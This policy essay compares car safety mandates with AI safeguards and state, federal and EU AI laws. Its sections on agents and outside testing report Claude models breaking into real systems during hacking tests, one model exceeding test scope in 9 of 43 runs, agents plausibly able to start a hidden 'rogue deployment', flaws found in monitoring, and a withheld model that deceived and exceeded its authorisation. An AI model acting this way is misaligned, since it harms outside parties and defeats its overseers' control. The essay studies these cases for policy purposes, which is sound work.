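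The two clearest cases suggest that disasters matter most for rules that would fail a cost-benefit test. Cameras and train control both failed it, and both became law because Congress ordered them after deaths that people remembered. Stability control didn't need a disaster because the agency could show that its benefits exceeded its costs. Two cases can't establish this pattern, and side guards are an exception, since they failed the same test and had the support of grieving families but were not required.

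A disaster can also speed up a law without speeding up the installation of the device it requires. Train control became law 34 days after a disaster, but installing it took twelve years. The camera law took six years to produce a rule, and the cameras took another four to reach every new car.

The safety board records its recommendations and how the recipients responded. A researcher could look at every accident after which the board recommended a new device and check whether the deadliest ones led to requirements more often than the others. The comparison would need to account for how strongly the industry objected and whether a working product existed, since both probably affect whether Congress acts while the public is still angry.

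### Whether voluntary adoption hastened or replaced the rule

When NHTSA proposed its stability control rule, carmakers had already fitted the technology to 29 percent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011. Nearly half of new cars had rear-seat reminders, and about nine in ten had some form of automatic braking, before the rules requiring them were final. Few trailers have side guards, no car on sale detects alcohol passively, and most saw makers never adopted a brake. Among recent rules for cars, voluntary adoption looks like a step towards a mandate rather than a substitute for one. It gives NHTSA crash data, lowers the cost and leaves fewer companies with a reason to object.

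Voluntary adoption can also make a rule less urgent, as it did for automatic braking, and reduce the benefit the rule adds. Even the stability control rule, which was issued quickly, accounted for only about a quarter of the lives the device would save, because the agency attributed the rest to vehicles that would have had it anyway. The camera rule accounted for just over a fifth of the lives cameras would save.

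The yearly figures for stability control give some idea of what a mandate adds. According to NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2009-2011*, the share of new light trucks with the system, including sport utility vehicles, rose from 34 percent of 2006 models to 69 percent of 2008 models, before the requirement applied. Light trucks were well known to be prone to rollover, and NHTSA had published rollover ratings since 2001. The share of passenger cars with the system rose only from 20 to 25 percent over the same period. The requirement began to apply with 2009 models, and the share of cars rose to 47 percent that year, 76 percent the next and 92 percent by 2011. Without the requirement, cars would probably have reached that level much later.

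Even the growth that came before a rule may not be purely voluntary, because manufacturers can see a rule coming. NHTSA faced this problem when it estimated the effect of the camera requirement. If the market alone caused all the growth in cameras, 73 percent of new vehicles would have had one by 2018 without the rule. If the law and the long rulemaking caused half of the recent growth, the figure would have been 59 percent, and the law and the rule together would have prevented about 50 percent more harm than in the first case, at about 50 percent more cost. The agency thought 73 percent was more likely but couldn't prove it. Carmakers sell many of the same models in countries where no camera rule was pending at the time, so comparing how quickly cameras spread there and in the United States would give a reasonable estimate of how much of the "voluntary" adoption was a response to the law.

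## AI safeguards that exist now: what they do, what they cost and who uses them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have adopted some safeguards mostly before any law required them, as carmakers did with stability control. The evidence for these safeguards is uneven. Some are close to stability control, which worked and had a known price, while others are closer to the alcohol sensor, which nobody could yet buy.

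### Filters that block help with weapons

A filter is a second AI model that reads a conversation while the main model is answering. The developer trains the filter on examples of dangerous and harmless requests, and it cuts the answer off if the user seems to be seeking help with, say, a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run such filters on its strongest models since May 2025.

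The first version added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests, according to Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the same company that needs less computing. A small check reads signals from inside the main model on every exchange and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. The small check can be oversensitive, because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing but doesn't refuse anyone. In a trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged one exchange in 2,000. It added about a fortieth as much computing as an earlier design, which had added 50 percent more than the first version, and this suggests an increase of roughly 1 percent over running the model alone.

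Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the new system, and none found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the test programme had got past an intermediate version, but only with a lot of effort. The testing is still far better evidence than NHTSA had for the seat-belt interlock, which it had tried on some rental cars.

If a filter flags one message in 2,000, a person who sends 20 messages a day would get a refusal about once every hundred days. Biologists would get them more often, and most people never would. Most of those refusals are probably mistakes, since few people ask for help with weapons, but a mistaken refusal is much less of a problem than a car that won't start, because the user can rephrase the question or try another company's model. A terrorist can also switch models, so filters protect the public fully only if every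 capable model has one.

Hacking is harder to filter, because an engineer testing a company's defences asks for much the same help as a criminal. Cunningham and colleagues tested only questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not notice that its filters were not running on the conversations that about 50,000 contractors had with its models while rating and testing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, and staff read the 62 suspicious ones that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The company wrote that the discovery made it think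 similar problems were more likely, and it raised the risk rating it had published in February. Anthropic disabled its safeguard by accident, unlike the car owners who disconnected their seat-belt interlocks on purpose.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

Filters run on the developer's computers, so they do little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run elsewhere. Developers of these models can instead remove dangerous material from the training text, so that there is less dangerous information to extract from the model.

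In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering dangerous biology out of training data by training several small models from scratch, identical except for their data. A keyword search showed that more than nine-tenths of the documents needed no further checks, and a small classifier checked the rest for biology useful for making weapons. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of dangerous biology without making them worse at anything else the researchers measured.

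The researchers then tried to teach the missing subject back to the models, as someone who had downloaded one might. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, more than ten times as many as models protected by earlier methods did. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and none of the defences in the study withstood every kind of attack.

The Chinese developer Moonshot applied the idea to a model more than 400 times larger, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training and published the model's files in early November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

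| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts to its data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |

The removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement in hacking, and the released model was still more than twice as good at hacking as its predecessor. One likely reason is that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 much further, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so the cuts could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Another is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve, and the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Weapons biology probably depends more on particular facts, which are easier to leave out of training.

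Moonshot did give something up, since a security company choosing between the two Chinese models on this test alone would pick DeepSeek's. Moonshot also can't correct the decision later, because an open model can't be recalled the way a faulty car can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

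### Watching and limiting AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands, editing files or using websites. Developers limit what agents can do in several ways, often together:

1. They run the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment cut off from other systems.
2. They give it only the accounts and files that the task needs.
3. Another model reads the record of what the agent did and flags anything suspicious for a person. Some systems also block risky actions immediately.
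4. A person reviews the agent's changes before they take effect.

The monitoring model uses extra computing power. Users notice these limits more than they notice filters because stopping for each approval slows the agent down, and a busy user may be tempted to approve everything in advance.

Much of the public evidence on these safeguards comes from failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic found the cases by searching records, but it found one of them seven months after it happened. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, found three cases. It left out the records containing the fourth, from January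 2026, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, using an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

The UK institute had deliberately left internet access on in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without its filters against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default. Because some of the safeguards were missing, these results are weak evidence of how often an agent would get past working ones.

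Better evidence on that would come from outsiders attacking a company's real monitoring. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge.

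Competition weakens this safeguard less than most, because a company whose agents delete files or break into strangers' systems will lose customers, and its own computers are the most exposed. But the company also wants its agents to do research quickly, and every check slows them down.

### Testing by outsiders before release

In an outside test, a developer gives another organisation access to a model before releasing it to the public. The testers set it difficult tasks, look for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and write up what they find. The main drawback for the developer is delay, and users never notice the test.

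METR's tests of two Claude models in 2026 illustrate the testing conditions. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, so METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and no pay. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

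The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) buys many of the cars it crash-tests, and carmakers can't edit its ratings. METR, which evaluates AI models, has to ask developers for access to them. Neither organization can stop a sale, but car buyers can compare IIHS ratings, and there is no agreed safety score for AI models.

The hardest thing to test for is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. In October METR published a short review of that report's argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause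 a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. Their reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters more than the agreement itself, because that reason will eventually stop applying as models become more capable.

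In mid-October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors have. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

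### Marking AI-made images and text

Developers mark AI-made images in two main ways. They can attach a signed record of which program made the image to the file, or add a watermark, which alters the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect. A text watermark uses a secret key to slightly change how the model chooses between equally suitable words. Anyone with the key can find the resulting pattern in a long enough passage.

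Marking AI output is cheap and hard for users to notice. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers reported comparing about 20 million answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, some with a text watermark and some without, and finding no meaningful difference in users' ratings. But platforms often don't pass the information on to viewers. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a signed record of its origin to eight social media platforms, and only one told viewers that the video wasn't real. Marking also doesn't protect against people who use models that don't add marks.

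Competition has mattered most in watermarking text. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a text watermark it considered 99.9 percent effective on long enough passages, but hadn't released it. In a company survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use the chatbot less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The watermark would help teachers and readers, but some paying users want to pass off the chatbot's writing as their own. Automatic pedestrian braking had a similar problem, since the buyer paid and someone else benefited, but drivers also wanted to avoid hitting pedestrians.

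### Protecting minors in companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or romantic partner. Companies protect children who use them by asking for or estimating the user's age, then limiting sexual content, time or open-ended conversation for those who seem to be under 18. Some also look for signs of self-harm and respond by referring the user to a helpline or warning their parents.

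In November 2025, Character.AI, a companion service that families had sued over the deaths of teenage users, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, and in early 2026 began estimating users' ages from signals such as when they are active. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age, for example with a photograph of their face.

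There is some evidence that the responses have improved. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote and graded the test, which wasn't limited to minors. Evidence that fewer young people come to harm would be much more useful but much harder to collect, because the harms are rare and have many causes.

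The age estimate is the part that most resembles passive alcohol detection. It requires no action from users, and it will restrict some adults by mistake. At the same accuracy, though, a smaller share of its flags would be mistakes, because minors are a much larger share of chatbot users than drunk drivers are of drivers. Mill's objection to paternalism also doesn't apply to children, although adults may still object to having to send a company a photograph. A teenager turned away by one service can open another, so a careful company loses customers without necessarily protecting them.

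### Which safeguards are ready

| Safeguard | Does the user notice it? | Whom it mainly protects | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filters | Only when refused | The public | Well tested for biology and chemistry, and cheap |
| Removing dangerous data | Rarely | The public | Works on small models for biology, weak so far for hacking |
| Limits on agents | Often | The developer, its customers and outsiders | In use, with unknown failure rates |
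| Outside testing | No | The public | In use, but can't rule out misalignment |
| Marking AI-made material | Rarely | Viewers and readers | Works, but few platforms show the marks |
| Protections for minors | Yes | The young user | In use, with little evidence of effect |

Filters against biological weapons are the AI safeguard closest to an available, proven safety device. Their false-alarm rate has been measured, their cost is known, and people have spent a long time trying to defeat them. The main gap in the evidence is that Anthropic's own staff designed and ran most of the testing. Removing biology data from training may work nearly as well, but somebody needs to repeat the experiment on a model as large as those companies now release.

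Misalignment detection is the AI safeguard most like the alcohol sensor, and it is less ready in one way. Engineers can check an alcohol sensor against a blood test, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a model would act against its developers in an untested situation. Testers therefore can't easily work out how often their tests are wrong. A requirement to run such tests and publish the results would be feasible now, but a requirement to pass them would not mean much yet.

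### What developers do without being required to

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will adopt when its models reach them. Some US states now require one. AI companies write their own thresholds and can change them, whereas the carmakers in the automatic braking pledge all promised to meet the same track test.

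Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in 2026. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company believes its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, since the old wording was vague, but a model that might have triggered stricter safeguards under the old wording doesn't trigger them under the new one.

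The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Thomas sees this as a collective action problem of the kind Olson described. A company that spends more on safety releases its models later, then loses customers and the investors it needs for its next model. Thomas adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by shortening its safety testing.

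Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that the company has become less committed to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner who had listed the dropped commitment among nine complaints. Amodei said the company needed the change for flexibility, and pointed to safety measures that had cost it money, including its strict biology filters and its delay in releasing an earlier model. He also argued that a company is far more effective at raising standards across the industry if it is among the leaders. Mowshowitz accepts that some of these steps were costly, but thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them.

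Both sides can be right, because some commitments burden a company far more than others. A filter that adds about 1 percent to computing costs is easy to keep even as rivals advance. A promise to pause could lose a company its place in the market, and no company can know in advance how long the pause would last. If competition were the main pressure, one would expect companies to keep the safeguards that add little expense and drop the promises that threaten their market position, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

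OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company will hold back a model over safety concerns when no law requires it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to what it was authorised to do.

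Holding the model back cost OpenAI less than a pause would have, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold it, since a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. Withholding a model that customers liked and that endangered only other people would be a harder test.

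## How attempts to require AI safeguards have fared

On the last weekend of September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed two safety bills by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 961, vetoed on Saturday, would have required new cars to warn drivers who were speeding. SB 1047, vetoed on Sunday, would have required companies training the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature had passed both by wide margins at the end of August. Because the bills had the same author, legislature and governor, any difference in how they fared comes mostly from what they required and who objected.

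### What the two bills required

In its final form, SB 961 was a very mild safety mandate. From the 2030 model year, new cars would have had to give one brief visual and audio signal each time the driver went more than 10 mph over the speed limit. CalMatters' bill summary, *SB 961* (2024), lists exemptions, including cars without GPS or a front camera. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 961 (Wiener)* (2024) cited a European estimate that the technology costs €47 to €62 a car if it shares a camera with automatic braking.

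SB 1047 demanded far more of far fewer people. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to:

1. protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down promptly, before starting to train it;
2. write a safety protocol, follow it, and publish a version with the secrets removed;
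3. test before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm";
4. keep the model off the market if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained;
5. hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting largely on its own. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. For later violations, the maximum rose to 30 percent.

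The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have covered copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded. The law's size threshold applied only to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. Because computing gets cheaper every year, developers would soon have been able to do that many calculations for less than $100 million and avoid the law.

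### How both bills shrank

The first version of California's SB 961 would have stopped cars from going more than 10 mph over the speed limit, according to Courthouse News' *California governor vetoes high-profile AI regulation bill*. The Verge's *The surprisingly not-so-doomed effort to force U.S. drivers to stop speeding* reported that drivers opposed it so fiercely that the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, had to rewrite it. He later conceded that the bill "would not have passed with the active speed limiter" (Michigan Public's *Should your car warn you that you're speeding?* (2024)).

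Wiener also said that warnings worked well, and a Dutch trial with 50 serious speed offenders offers some evidence for that. Drivers whose cars only warned them cut the share of distance they drove above the limit from 28 percent to 9 percent. Those whose cars held them to the limit cut it from 26 percent to 5 percent. Both groups went back to their old habits once the devices were removed. But the transport committee's staff doubted that a single brief signal would deter the worst drivers.

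Companies and researchers, rather than users, pushed for the changes to SB 1047. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes them. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false safety certificates. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Brookings, a research institute, thought the new standard was probably less rigorous but more legally certain, because courts have applied it for centuries.

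The most important amendment would have let the state fine a developer only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Under a similar rule for cars, a company could sell cars without brakes and be fined only once a crash had happened or was imminent. The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous release, but Calvin said the bar for such an order was high. Other amendments made the bill stricter by requiring developers to publish their protocols and auditors to follow binding rules.

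### Who objected

The opponents of SB 961 included the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the state's car dealers and the California Chamber of Commerce. The Alliance told legislators that American speed limit signs were too sparse for speed warning systems to work reliably. Nine Republican senators asked for a veto, arguing that the bill burdened responsible drivers for the sake of a reckless minority (Jones, Seyarto and colleagues (2024), in *Request for Veto of SB 961 (Wiener)*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 961 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the state's two big automobile clubs among the supporters. Cincinnati's automobile club led the campaign against speed governors in 1923, but motorists' organisations seem able to accept a warning beep.

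AI companies were divided over SB 1047. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it premature and said it would duplicate federal work. Opponents argued that compliance costs could cripple startups (The Markup, 2024), though few startups spend $100 million training one model. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill, and Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, also backed it, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

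Almost no ordinary AI user would have noticed SB 1047, because it regulated what happened inside AI companies. Its defeat is therefore better evidence for the producer explanation than the defeat of SB 961, whose author had already made concessions to drivers. The evidence is still imperfect, because several members of Congress and some independent researchers also opposed SB 1047.

### The governor's reasons

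Newsom rejected SB 961, a speed-warning bill, because federal law already governed vehicle safety. He wrote that a California requirement would create a patchwork of regulations and risk disrupting the federal government's assessment of the technology. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce had made both points to legislators that summer, in nearly the same words. He may have held the same view independently, but he received the industry's case in a form he could adopt without changes. Two years later, the United States still does not require speed warnings.

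The argument also had a legal weakness. Federal law bars a state from setting its own standard where a federal standard covers the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, but no federal standard covered speed warnings. Legislative staff still warned that a court might strike the bill down because federal regulation of cars is so extensive.

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, calling for federal policy "rather than a patchwork of state laws". Newsom (2024) did not adopt that argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected instead that the bill judged models by their size. He argued that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even when it did something trivial.

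If size was the real problem, the solution was a law covering more developers, but the companies wanted one that required less of them. The law he signed the next year suggests that the companies' objection influenced him more.

### Laws that mostly require disclosure

On 29 September 2025, a year after the second veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 calculations. Developers above it whose revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. SB 53 drops SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, its yearly audits and its ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model.

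The highest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that has to publish a framework, earns that in about 17.5 hours. The law usefully lets the state fine a company for breaking its own published framework, but the company writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version and explains why.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its strongest provision at the last stage. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million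 and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, two years after SB 1047's would have started.

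| Law | Main duty | Starts | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents in 15 days | January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents in 72 hours | January 2027 | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus yearly outside audits | January 2027, audits in 2028 | Disclosure that outsiders check |
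| EU AI Act, largest models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Some safeguards, mostly of the company's choosing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Manage risks, keep a person in control | December 2027, or August 2028 inside products | Safeguards |
| California SB 243 | Protect chatbot users, especially minors | January 2026 | Safeguards |

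No American law on frontier models yet requires a particular safeguard, such as a filter against weapons questions, and none sets a test that a model must pass. Legislators may have had good reason to avoid such specific requirements, which could soon be out of date. But filters against biological weapons were already working in May 2025, before the New York or California legislature finished its bill.

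In November 2026, California officials and legislators were once again discussing emergency shutdowns, along with independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

### The European Union's law and its postponements

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of these laws. It bans a few uses, such as AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause serious harm. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these larger models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

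Fines for these developers can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could owe $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to reduce risks, but it leaves them a lot of freedom to decide which risks are acceptable.

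The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, come closer to a classic safety mandate. They require risk management, good data, and a person able to overrule the system. The EU has postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

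Part of the delay came from the European standards bodies, which hadn't finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Unready tests also delayed alcohol sensors in cars. Industry pressed for the delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Most of these companies use AI rather than train the largest models, so they are a different group from the one that fought SB 1047. Congress similarly postponed the train control deadline, and the railroads eventually complied.

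### Chatbots and children

Legislators have been more willing to require actual safeguards when they could name a victim. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and campaigned for California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025.

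SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referral to a crisis line. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Lawsuits by families may worry a company more than a state fine, because families can sue without waiting for the attorney general to act.

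On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have forbidden companies to offer companion chatbots to minors if the bots could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. He said it might lead to a complete ban on minors using the products. His reading was plausible, because a developer can't easily promise that a chatbot will never say something, but a strict standard would also have pushed companies to make the bots more predictable.

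Grieving families supported SB 961 as well. Joe Martinez, who had lost his son to a speeding driver, said he had hoped Newsom would stand with victims like him (Walk San Francisco's *Governor Newsom vetoes vehicle speed technology bill* (2024)). The outcomes probably differed partly because a chatbot rule for minors restricts almost no voters, while a speed warning would reach every driver who bought a new car. The chatbot companies were also facing lawsuits already, so they could benefit from a clear rule.

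Lawmakers and state attorneys general have continued to act on online harms to children. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on the issue, some covering chatbots, Tech Policy Press reported. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

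### The dispute over preemption

A federal AI law can displace state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Companies have asked for this since the first state bills appeared. Their best argument is that a developer sells the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of rules would cost a lot and add little safety. So far the differences are small. For example, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit. The argument would be much stronger if two states required conflicting safeguards.

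Opponents reply that, in the United States, only state legislatures have acted. Wiener pointed out that Wisconsin moved to require seat belts in cars in 1962, years before the federal government did.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The Trump administration kept trying to block state AI laws, with an executive order in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026, while states went on passing them (*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS). A president can't cancel state laws directly, so the order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

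In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group, responded that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (ArcaMax). It was hard to judge whether the draft did so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft, unlike the state laws, covered incidents in which nobody had yet been harmed. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developers to escape their controls, which the state laws include.

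By July the draft had become the FRONTIER Act, which still aimed at uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November Trahan released a new version that set minimum standards and let states go further, a substantial setback in six months for supporters of preemption.

### The federal proposals of late 2026

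Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill for AI, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither proposal had a date for a vote. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders to hold a vote on their own safety bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

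By 4 December three broader proposals had emerged, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds the draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October.

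| Proposal | Backers | What it adds | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards | The regulator could block it |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Licensing | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | The regulator could block it |
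| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Evaluators who need no licence | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

MONITOR would put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to satisfy the regulator before selling anything, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove that a product it might have had little time to examine posed an imminent catastrophe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said this wording wasn't precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

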